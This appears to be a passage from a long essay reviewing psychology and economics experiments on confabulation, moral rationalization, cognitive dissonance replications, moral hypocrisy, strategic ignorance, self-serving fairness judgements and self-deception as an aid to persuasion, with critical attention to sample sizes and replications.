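Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, anything a patient glimpses to the left of centre reaches only the right half, and in most people only the left half can speak. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed a snow scene to the right half of one patient's brain and a chicken's claw to the left half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a shovel, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

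The half of his brain that gave this explanation had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter", which uses the information it has to explain whatever the person does. The experimenters knew why the hand had chosen the shovel, so this is unusually clear evidence that someone can invent a reason and offer it sincerely. But these studies included only a few such patients, all with long histories of epilepsy, and most people's brains are not divided in this way.

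Researchers needed a way to produce the same effect in healthy people. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. A year earlier, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had published an experiment that could start such a programme. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph.

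People spotted only about 13% of the switches at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to about a quarter. Some gave reasons that could not have produced their choice. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had picked wore none. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness. When their team compared the wording of the reasons people gave for real and switched choices, they found few differences. If people had been reporting real reasons in one case and inventing them in the other, one might have expected the two sets to differ more.

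Most people care little about which of two strangers is prettier, so the effect might disappear when the subject matters to them. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested this with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a survey of twelve moral statements, some about general principles and some about issues in the news, and asked how far they agreed with each. A hidden patch of glue then lifted two of the statements off the page and exposed opposite ones underneath, so that the person's original marks stood beside the reversed statements. The experimenter then asked for an explanation of each answer. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked.

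People with stronger opinions noticed the trick more often, so it works best on weakly held views. A few participants may also have thought that they had misread the question, or have been too polite to object. Even so, many defended a moral position that they had rejected minutes earlier, and their arguments cannot have produced their original answer. They were rationalizing, but it is hard to find an evolved drive that the new position would have served. A wish to seem consistent, which Yong and colleagues describe, would explain the result better, and so would trust in their own handwriting. The experiment also suggests some caution about moral surveys, because if people can reverse an answer without noticing, their answers may be weak evidence of their final goals.

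*People confabulate with high confidence* reviews choice blindness in economic, political and moral decisions, but adds that in other tasks people have reasonable insight into what drives their choices.

### Criticising one's own arguments

Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people will judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this with a version of the switching trick. Participants solved a series of logic problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. They then saw answers and arguments that supposedly came from other participants, and could change their minds. For one problem, the experimenters showed participants their own answer and argument as if they were someone else's, and told them that they had given a different answer.

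Many participants noticed that the argument was their own. Of those who did not, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected it. They did so more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, so distrust of strangers alone does not explain the rejections. They could tell good arguments from bad ones reasonably well, but had not done so carefully when they first gave the arguments as their own.

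The experiment used logic problems, and nobody had much reason to want a particular answer. The participants who missed the switch may also have been less attentive or less sure of themselves than the rest. Even so, the experiment gives the revision hypothesis some support. The meat eater who is satisfied with her excuse may be able to see what is wrong with it, and might do so if she heard it from someone else, though the experiment doesn't show whether she would then change her diet.

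### Moral judgements without reasons

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model of moral judgement. On this model, a person who hears about an action usually feels quickly that it is right or wrong, without being aware of any steps that led to the feeling. She looks for reasons afterwards, mainly when she has to justify herself to someone else. Haidt compared her to a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth.

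Haidt's model does allow reasons to change people's minds. One person's arguments can affect another's judgement, usually by leading her to see the case differently and so feel differently about it. Her friends' judgements can also influence her without any argument. A person can also reason her way to a judgement alone, or think about a case until a competing feeling arises, but Haidt thought that such private reflection was rare outside groups such as philosophers. Studies of moral reflection have since tested more directly whether people often revise their moral views in this way.

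Part of Haidt's evidence came from interviews he conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, which they described in an unpublished manuscript in 2000. In one story the 30 students judged, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong. The interviewer reminded students who mentioned inbreeding that the siblings had used contraception, and told those who mentioned emotional harm that there had been none. Many students gave up one reason after another but kept their verdict, and some admitted that they could not explain it. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

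The interviews come close to the first test that Schwitzgebel and Ellis proposed for rationalization, which is whether a person keeps her conclusion after losing her reasons. But the test works only if the interviewer has refuted those reasons, and in 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued that he had not. Most of the people they asked did not believe that Julie and Mark's actions were harmless. These people may have been right to be sceptical, since a decision can be wrong even if nothing bad comes of it, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Others thought it wrong to break a moral rule for pleasure even if nobody suffers, and the interviewer could not refute that by arguing that there was no harm. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who endorsed one of these reasons, they found hardly any dumbfounding.

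Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that people can endorse a reason without having based their judgment on it, since someone who is rationalizing will readily agree with a good reason that a researcher offers. In 2017 McHugh's team had looked for dumbfounding in recorded interviews and computer tasks, separately counting people who admitted they had no reason and people who merely repeated that the act was wrong. They found both responses, though how often depended on how they asked. In three further studies, published in 2020, they applied a stricter test, counting participants as having a reason only if they mentioned it before seeing it on a list and also endorsed it later. In two of the studies they also checked whether people who objected to possible harm applied the same standard to other risky activities. Few people passed all these checks, and dumbfounding reappeared. The team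 later also reported it in samples from China, India, the Middle East and North Africa.

How much dumbfounding researchers find therefore depends on what they count as having a reason. Royzman's test is too generous to people who pick up a reason only when a researcher supplies it, and McHugh's may be too harsh on people who have a reason but express it badly. Some people probably do hold on to moral verdicts they cannot support, but those verdicts need not be foolish. A cook who boils kidney beans because her mother did has a sound habit that she cannot properly explain, and a moral feeling might also contain useful information.

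An evolved drive is a more plausible hidden cause here than in the stocking experiment. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit serious diseases, so selection could well have given people an aversion to incest. But the interviews cannot establish this, because a strict upbringing would produce the same answers. Haidt's team also offered the students two dollars to sign a paper selling their souls, though the paper stated that it was not a binding contract. Many refused and had trouble explaining why. Their reluctance would be hard to trace to anything specific that helped our ancestors reproduce.

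### Cognitive dissonance and its replication

In the experiments described so far, people explained a judgement they had already made. Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash, tests whether explaining a judgement can also change it.

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the classic experiment. Male students at Stanford spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, and another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the tasks had been fun. Later an interviewer asked everyone to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. Students who had not told anyone the tasks were fun averaged −0.45, those paid $20 to say so averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35.

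In Leon Festinger's theory, the amount of dissonance depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* stands for the thoughts that clash with what a person has done and *C* for the thoughts that fit with it. A student who had lied for $20 had an excellent reason for lying, which made *C* large and the dissonance small. With only $1 to justify the lie, a student could reduce his discomfort by deciding that it had not been much of a lie. However, Festinger and Carlsmith had only 20 students in each group after excluding 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group. The reasons for exclusion included being suspicious, refusing the money and telling the assistant the truth. Students who refuse to lie, or who confess, may be those least inclined to change their minds, so leaving them out could have exaggerated the effect.

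Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of payment. They had people write an essay against their own opinion, a design called induced compliance. They reminded some that they were free to refuse and simply told the others to write it. People who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that they will change their opinions more. Nisbett and Wilson cite a study of this kind in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell asked participants what they had thought a week earlier. Those who had changed their opinions said they had held the new ones all along.

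*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this design. The test was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found a very large difference between groups, of 2.4 standard deviations. The new study recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822. In nearly every laboratory, students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. A comparison group suggested other topics for the university to look into. Most students had given their opinion on fees at least a week earlier.

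| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Wrote for the policy, simply told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer but made no significant difference to their opinions. Writing in favour of the policy did affect opinions, leaving both groups that did so about half a point more favourable than the comparison group, though still strongly opposed. They also felt more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who had freely written for the policy, those who felt most uncomfortable were the least favourable to it afterwards. This is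 hard to explain if discomfort drives the change, unless changing their minds had already relieved the other students' discomfort.

Vaidis and colleagues concluded that free choice does not reliably produce the effect and that earlier findings from this design are in serious doubt. They thought the effect of writing the essay might support Festinger's original idea, in which inconsistency matters more than choice. That effect might equally come from self-persuasion, because students who spend several minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some convincing. This explanation predates the classic experiment, and Festinger and Carlsmith discussed earlier studies in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who read one out.

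The critics mainly object that the students who were simply told to write still felt fairly free, with average ratings near the middle of the scale, and so may have experienced dissonance too. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, using each student's rating of how free they felt. Among those who had written against their own views, only students who reported a lot of freedom had moved towards what they wrote. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that this is only a correlation, since a student who cares strongly about fees may feel less free to argue for raising them and also be harder to persuade. They add that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and researchers had still counted those results as support for the theory.

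Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), point to thousands of other experiments on dissonance, many using different methods. They also ask why anyone would replicate an article in which only one of two experiments had found the predicted change of attitude. That is a fair question, but if the effect was already so unreliable in 1983, the case for it was weaker than textbooks suggested. Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed design cannot refute the whole theory, but they found more troubling problems when they surveyed 104 studies of induced compliance, including their own. The earlier studies averaged about 17 people per group, when detecting a typical effect in social psychology would take about 86. None had registered its plans in advance, which would have made it harder for researchers to pick out flattering results afterwards.

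This also weakens the case for motivated reasoning. Kunda's best evidence that motives slant conclusions was the tranquilizer experiment by Cooper and others in 1978. Sleegers and colleagues include it in their list of studies, with 60 people in six groups. It now provides little evidence, because it used the same design that failed in the large replication.

Even if Festinger was right, the motive he proposed is a wish to avoid inconsistency, which is different from a desire for status, sex or food. The students in the large replication also moved against their own interests. The researchers had kept only those who expected to be at the same university the following year, so most stood to pay more if fees went up, yet thinking of arguments for an increase made them less hostile to it. The shift was small, and the students risked nothing by giving an opinion on a questionnaire, but a theory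 in which reasoning only ever defends what benefits the reasoner would not have predicted it.

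## Experiments on self-interest presented as fairness

The people who explained their choice of stockings or photographs had little to gain from giving one answer over another. In other experiments, researchers have supplied a motive by making an unfair choice more pleasant or better paid than a fair one. They then know what a participant could gain from an excuse, and can remove the excuse to see whether she still behaves unfairly.

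### Coin flips and moral hypocrisy

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked students to assign one task to themselves and another to a fellow participant. One task offered a reward, and the other was dull and unrewarded. In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997), where nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task. In later studies the experimenters supplied a coin and suggested that flipping it would be a fair way to decide. Students could use the coin or ignore it, and nobody watched them.

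About half of the people who flipped a fair coin should have won the better task, but between 85% and 90% of them ended up with it. If ten people flip honestly, nine or more will win in only about one experiment in a hundred. Out of every 100 people who flipped, about 50 must have lost, and roughly 35 to 40 of them took the better task anyway. Yet people who took the better task after flipping felt prouder and less guilty, and rated their decision as more moral, than people who took it without flipping. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning a wish to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires.

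Nobody else saw the coin land, so the students seem to have been trying to appear fair partly to themselves. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways of doing this. A student might misperceive what she had done, for instance by deciding after the flip that heads meant she got the better task. Or she might know what she had done but avoid comparing it with her standards. Labelling the two sides of the coin ruled out the first possibility, and most people who flipped still got the better task. But when the experimenters put students in front of a mirror, which tends to make people compare their conduct with their standards, only about half of those who flipped got the better task.

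Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in a second paper titled *Moral hypocrisy*, tested two less damning explanations. One was that the students had not been thinking about fairness when they overrode the coin, and the other was that the honest winners accounted for the high moral ratings. The results supported neither. It remains possible that people flip in good faith, hoping to get the better task fairly, and decide to ignore the coin only after losing. In that case, ignoring the coin would show weak will, and the decision to flip it would not have been hypocritical.

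The studies were small, and the three from 1997 had 80 participants in total, all female undergraduates. A later experiment gave a similar result without a coin. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* describes how 85% of 42 people passed up a computer's random assignment, gave themselves an easy task and left a tedious one for the next person. They thought this was fair. When people had to memorise strings of numbers while judging, they condemned their own choice as much as the same choice by a stranger. This suggests that excusing oneself takes some mental effort and that the first reaction is stricter.

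### Declining to look

The meat eater could avoid an uncomfortable argument by never learning how farmers keep pigs. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, built a game to measure how often people avoid facts in this way. One player chooses option A or B, which determines how much she and an anonymous partner receive. In the basic version, A pays her $6 and her partner $1, while B pays them $5 each. Choosing B costs her $1 and gives her partner $4 more, and 74% of players chose it.

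In another version, a coin flip has already settled which of two games she is playing, but she doesn't know which.

| | Conflicting interests: player / partner | Shared interests: player / partner |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

Her payments are the same in both games, and she can click a button to see her partner's for free. About half the players did not click. Among those actually in the game with conflicting interests, the share who chose B fell to 37%. Of these players, everyone who had not clicked took the $6, while three-quarters of those who had clicked chose B.

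A player who has not looked has a respectable reason to choose A. Either option would bring her partner $3 on average, so choosing B would cost her a dollar without raising her partner's expected payment. But she has this reason only because she chose not to look. If she looked and then picked whichever option gave her partner $5, she would lose 50 cents on average and her partner would gain $2. Most people accept that rate when they can see the payments, giving up $1 so that their partner gains $4. Anyone who shares because she cares about her partner's money should therefore also look.

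Suppose a player values each dollar her partner gets as much as *a* dollars of her own, and knowingly taking $6 at her partner's expense feels as bad to her as losing *g* dollars. When she can see the payments, sharing is worth 5 + 5*a* to her and taking is worth 6 + *a* − *g*, so she shares if 4*a* + *g* is more than 1. When the payments are hidden, choosing A without looking is worth 6 + 3*a* on average. Looking and then doing the fair thing is worth 5.5 + 5*a* on average, so she looks only if *a* is more than 0.25. Guilt doesn't affect this second choice, because she never knowingly takes her partner's money. She therefore shares in the first version but declines to look in the second if *a* is less than 0.25 and 4*a* + *g* is more than 1.

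A player with *a* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.8 will share if she is shown the payments, but will choose not to look if they are hidden. She cares a little about her partner's money and a good deal more about not knowingly taking it. The calculation assumes that refusing to look causes no guilt. Some people probably feel guilty about refusing, and they would look even if they cared little about their partner.

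Players may also have avoided clicking because a click takes effort and delays the payment, or because people often feel less responsible for what they fail to do than for what they do. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the partner's payments and one that did not, so that every player had to open something. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not find out who had chosen what. When the partner's payments were visible, 78% of players shared, compared with 22% when they were hidden. The experiment was very small, with 54 students, only half of whom made the choices. Unlike in the original, most players who looked and found a conflict took the $6 anyway.

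Replication matters especially in this field, because journals have retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty. One of them, published in 2012, reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, and outside researchers found fabricated data in it. The wiggle room result does not depend on those papers, but the original comparison involved only 35 people. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with 213 people and made a local children's hospital the recipient. The share of people choosing selfishly rose from 17% when the payments were visible to 55% when they were hidden, almost the same increase as in the original. Each participant faced both situations, so the difference cannot have come from one group containing more selfish people than the other.

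*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons of this kind, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of people avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. This drop is less than half the one in the original game, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the design. The pattern across studies fits the idea that people avoid information to protect their good opinion of themselves. In a separate summary, Vu suggests that moralising about a decision may threaten that opinion and so encourage people to avoid the information, though this still needs systematic testing.

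People can also use risk as an excuse. In a 2015 study by the economist Christine Exley, people valued a lottery ticket that would pay a charity if it won. They valued the ticket almost ten percentage points lower when the alternative was a certain payment to themselves than when it was a certain payment to the charity. Even a 5% chance that the donation would fail apparently gave people an excuse to keep the money. Ahumada and colleagues also found this effect, at about half the size, but they did not find that people who used one excuse were more likely to use the other. People who were plainly selfish in one game tended to be selfish in another, but excuse-making did not carry over like this. Either it depends more on the situation than on the person, or people feel they can use only a limited number of excuses in one session.

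### Plaintiffs and defendants

Looking away works only when a person can avoid the facts. In many disputes both sides have all the facts and still disagree about what is fair, because more than one principle of fairness is reasonable. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) cites an experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, who asked people to imagine that one of two workers had earned $25 for seven hours and to say what the other should get for ten. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours thought they should get $35.24, nearly the same hourly rate. When the other person had worked the ten hours, they thought $30.29 was fair, about halfway between equal hourly rates and equal pay. Both answers are defensible, but which one people chose shifted with what they stood to gain.

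Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues studied this in experiments on a lawsuit. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had thirty minutes to agree on a sum, and each paid simulated legal fees of $5,000 for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect.

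Across these experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Students gained by guessing correctly and knew that the other side had read the same material, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate in private. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much less likely to settle. That correlation alone would not show that biased guesses prevent settlements, since stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to compromise.

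A 1995 experiment by the same group with Colin Camerer addressed this objection by varying when students learned which side they were on. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the case. The rest read it, guessed the award and judged what was fair before learning their roles. The researchers reasoned that someone reading as a plaintiff notices and remembers the points that favour plaintiffs, whereas someone who has already made an unbiased estimate finds it harder to revise. All the pairs then bargained over the same case for the same stakes. Among those who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

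Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with students who bargained by computer. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less common, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication successful, partly because the effect seemed to come entirely from how students weighed the legal arguments, as the original theory predicted. I would be wary of the original figures, since an effect that shrinks this much on repetition was probably overstated.

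Telling students about the bias did not help. They expected the other side to show it and seemed to think they were immune themselves. In an experiment with 98 business students, Babcock and colleagues found that asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
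| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The instructions also warned students that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, which may have nudged their guesses towards the middle. But a warning about the bias alone had failed before, so the list probably mattered. Mercier and Sperber's theory would explain why, since people arguing for a side do not usually look for its weak points but can find them when asked.

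Experience does not seem to remove the bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of similar bias among experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate schoolteachers' contracts. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that strikes in simulated labour disputes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair wage were further apart. Giving negotiators more background information made the bias worse, perhaps because each side had more facts to choose from. Debaters' beliefs similarly drift toward the side they are assigned to argue.

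### Thinking badly of a partner

Someone who wants to take another person's money could decide that the person deserves to lose it. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, tested this with a "corruption game". Two players start with ten tokens each. One player, the allocator, decides how many to take from the other, her partner. Meanwhile, the partner can accept a side payment that lowers the value of everybody's tokens. The allocator does not know whether he has accepted it, but if she thinks he has, she may feel entitled to take more.

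The experimenters let some allocators take up to eight tokens and others only two. Partners did not know about these limits, so the limits could not affect how many partners were corrupt. Allocators who could take eight had more to gain from thinking their partner was corrupt, and they were more likely to think so. They also estimated that more of the other partners in the room were corrupt, even though they could win a prize for accuracy.

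Later experiments have given mixed results. Ahumada and colleagues repeated a version of the game in Pittsburgh, and Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a modified version in Cologne with a larger sample than the original. The table shows how much more common the belief in corruption was among allocators who could take eight tokens than among those who could take two.

| | Belief that own partner was corrupt | Estimated share of corrupt partners | Actual share of corrupt partners |
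|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues | +32.5 points | +15.1 points | 66% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | +22.5 points | +3.0 points | 26% |
| Verrina | −29 points | lower, but not significantly | 80% |

The Pittsburgh result for the allocator's own partner narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference in the estimated share was negligible. In Cologne, the effect on beliefs about one's own partner was in the opposite direction. Verrina had increased the side payment and made the instructions more neutral, among other changes, so the game may have felt different to the players. But a tendency that disappears or reverses under such changes is not reliable.

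Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, did reproduce the original difference with a larger sample in Switzerland. They also asked neutral observers to predict what partners would do. Allocators who could take eight tokens agreed with the observers and were close to the truth, while those who could take only two were biased towards thinking too well of their partners. In another game, where players could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent taking theirs, players were again no more cynical than observers. Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people like to think well of others, but do so less when it would mean giving up a chance to take money. If so, self-interest can sometimes make people's beliefs more accurate by reducing their tendency to think too well of others.

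### Paying to avoid an unfair choice

Some people will give up money to escape a situation in which they ought to share. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) gave players $10 to divide with a stranger. Players could instead leave with $9, and the stranger would never learn of the game. About a third took the $9. A purely selfish player would have kept all $10, and a player who cared about the stranger's income would have stayed and given him some of it. Regner (2016) notes that several other teams have also found that many people avoid sharing games, even at a cost to themselves.

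Hardly anyone paid to leave when the stranger would not have known about the game even if they stayed. So the players who paid to leave did so mostly to avoid someone else's disappointment. But Larson and Capra's players declined to look even though nobody could trace their choices to them, and Batson's students flipped their coins alone. People apparently want to look fair both to others and to themselves, and how much each matters varies with the situation.

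These results partly support the service hypothesis, because people's judgements of fairness moved towards whatever benefited them even though the facts had not changed. But the excuses would be pointless if people had only selfish motives. A student who did not care about fairness could take the better task without flipping the coin. In Ahumada and colleagues' experiment, 83% of people gave up a dollar for the hospital when they could see what it would do, so the standard of fairness also affected what they did with their money.

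The standard might be a final goal, or it might serve an evolved drive for a good reputation, and which it is affects what hypocrisy implies about whether human goals are fixed. In the algebra of the wiggle room game, a person who cares about her partner for his own sake has a high *a*, while one who mainly wants to avoid feeling guilty has a high *g*. Both share when they can see the payments. The people who chose to look and then gave up the dollar are the most likely to be the first kind, and both the original experiment and Larson and Capra's included some of them.

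Making the facts harder to avoid can improve conduct without changing either number. Similarly, the business students who listed the weaknesses in their case settled sooner, but this also saved them legal fees. Their reasoning gave them a more accurate estimate of what a judge would do, and they still wanted as good a grade as before.

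## Experiments on whether deceiving oneself helps persuade others

Students who knew from the start which side of a lawsuit they were on formed slanted views of it, which mainly made them less likely to settle. Trivers's theory implies that slanted beliefs also have a benefit, because people are more convincing when they believe what they say. To test this, researchers have to find out whether people who expect to persuade someone come to hold more convenient beliefs, and whether those beliefs then make them more persuasive.

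### An intelligence test followed by interviews

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested both steps with 288 people in Munich. Each participant belonged to an anonymous group of four and had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. Nobody learned their score. The experimenters then told half of them, the contestants, that they would later have short face-to-face interviews and could earn €15 by convincing an "employer" that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later play the employers, were not yet told about the interviews.

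Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two. To encourage honesty, the experimenters asked each person what chance of winning €3 in a lottery would be as attractive to her as a bet that paid €3 if she was in the top two. They then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than her answer, she entered a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, she got the bet on her test result. Her best strategy was to state her true belief, because any other answer could leave her with the worse option.

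The contestants' average estimate was 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. The correct average was 50%, since two of every four people are in the top two. The difference was barely significant (P = 0.049), and without one person in the comparison group who answered 5%, it shrinks to about 3.8 points and is no longer significant. But a follow-up experiment with 400 new participants, 100 of whom knew about the interviews in advance, gave averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (P = 0.006), so the effect is probably real, though small.

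The €3 prize did little to discourage small exaggerations. If every probability was equally likely to come up in the draw, a contestant who believed 57.8% and reported 62.0% lost about a quarter of a cent on average. She might have exaggerated so that the experimenters would not think her a liar when she made a bold claim in the interview. In a longer working paper on the same experiments, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) looked for signs of this motive and found none. They also found no sign that people raised their estimates to feel less guilty about lying, or out of wishful thinking. As the theory predicts, the effect was larger among people who expected employers to favour confident candidates, but this result was only marginally significant.

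People who knew nothing about the interviews were overconfident too, by about 8 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. In experiments that Zoë Chance and colleagues published in 2011, people who did well on a test because they could see an answer key then overestimated how they would do on later tests, even when they were paid for accurate predictions. So the prospect of persuading someone adds to overconfidence but can't be its only immediate cause.

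### What the extra confidence was worth

To test whether confidence persuades, the experimenters had to change contestants' confidence without changing anything else about them, so they showed each one a ball that a computer drew from an urn of 20. If the contestant was in the top two, 15 of the balls were black and five were red. Otherwise, five were black and 15 were red. A black ball was therefore evidence of being in the top two, but it was wrong a quarter of the time. Among contestants in the top two, only luck determined who saw black and who saw red, and the same was true among the rest.

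Each contestant then met four employers in turn and told each, in a single sentence, the probability that she was in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study her face and body language. Afterwards the employers estimated the probability themselves and could win €10 for accuracy. A black ball raised their estimates by 5.7 points. Each additional point of the contestant's private confidence raised them by about 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Controlling for the probability she stated reduced this effect only to 0.29, so employers seem to have responded to her manner as well as her words.

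These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the self-deception would help to persuade employers. Knowing about the interviews raised confidence by 4.2 points in the first experiment and 6.4 in the follow-up. Multiplying by 0.32 gives 1.3 and 2.0, so an employer who would otherwise have put a contestant's chances at 50% would put them at 51% or 52%. Given the uncertainty about the 0.32, the gain could be as low as 0.3 points or as high as 3.6. The calculation also assumes that the effect on employers is proportional to the change in confidence, even for changes much smaller than the 18 or so points produced by the colour of the ball.

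A contestant might have gained as much by lying. At a given level of private confidence, each extra point she claimed aloud was associated with an employer's estimate about 0.28 points higher. If the claim caused the higher estimate, exaggerating by another five to seven points would have had the same effect as the self-deception. Most contestants did claim more than they privately believed. Employers' estimates for the four contestants also had to add up to 200%, so one contestant could gain only at the others' expense, and none would have benefited if all four had deceived themselves equally.

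The follow-up experiment included a more direct test, in which half of the contestants learned about the interviews only after they had given their private estimates. Contrary to the experimenters' expectation, these contestants did no worse than those who had known earlier. By the end of the interviews the two groups were about equally confident, perhaps because those who learned late had raised their own confidence in the meantime. A gain of one or two points would have been hard to detect in any case.

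If self-deception works by hiding the signs of lying, private confidence should matter more when the listener is good at spotting them. In a third of the sessions in the first experiment, employers took a three-minute lesson on signs such as fidgeting and fast breathing. With these employers, the estimated effect of confidence was slightly negative and not significant, but their estimates were about 14 points higher for contestants who really were in the top two. This appears to contradict the theory, but only seven of the 48 contestants in these sessions drew a ball of the wrong colour (about twelve would be expected), which is too few to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of ability.

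### Gathering convenient evidence

Contestants in Munich had little to work with except their memories of the test. In other experiments people could choose what to learn, which gave them an easy way to reach a convenient belief. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) recorded how people gathered information before trying to persuade others. The researchers asked 306 people online to write about a fictional man called Mark and offered a bonus for persuasive writing, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. Some had to make him likeable, some unlikeable, and the rest could describe him as they found him.

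Participants first watched short videos of a man named Mark and could stop whenever they liked. Some saw him do good things first, such as returning a lost wallet, and bad things later, such as punching a friend. Others saw the videos in the opposite order. Those who had to write an essay portraying Mark as likeable stopped sooner if the good videos came first. They then thought better of him themselves, and readers found their essays more convincing.

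These results fit each step of the theory, but they also have a simpler explanation. Someone who has to write an advertisement may stop watching once she has enough material, then form an honest opinion of Mark from what she has seen. Her only mistake is forgetting that she has seen mostly his good side. Her essay may also be more convincing because she knows more good things about him, rather than because she believes in him.

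Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, returned to beliefs about oneself. They gave 600 people a 30-question general knowledge test online. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own score and rank for a reward. The other half did these tasks in the opposite order. Nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first.

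People who wrote the essay first believed they had outperformed 72.9% of the others, while those who gave their estimates first put the figure at 69.8%. Both groups ranked themselves far too high. The essay-first group also estimated that they had answered about two-thirds of a question more correctly, but this made them more accurate, because people in both groups tended to underestimate their scores. A wish to persuade raised people's estimates, and whether this made them less accurate depended on whether they would otherwise have overestimated or underestimated themselves. Because the essay came before the estimate, the results cannot show whether people became more confident in order to write it or because they had written it.

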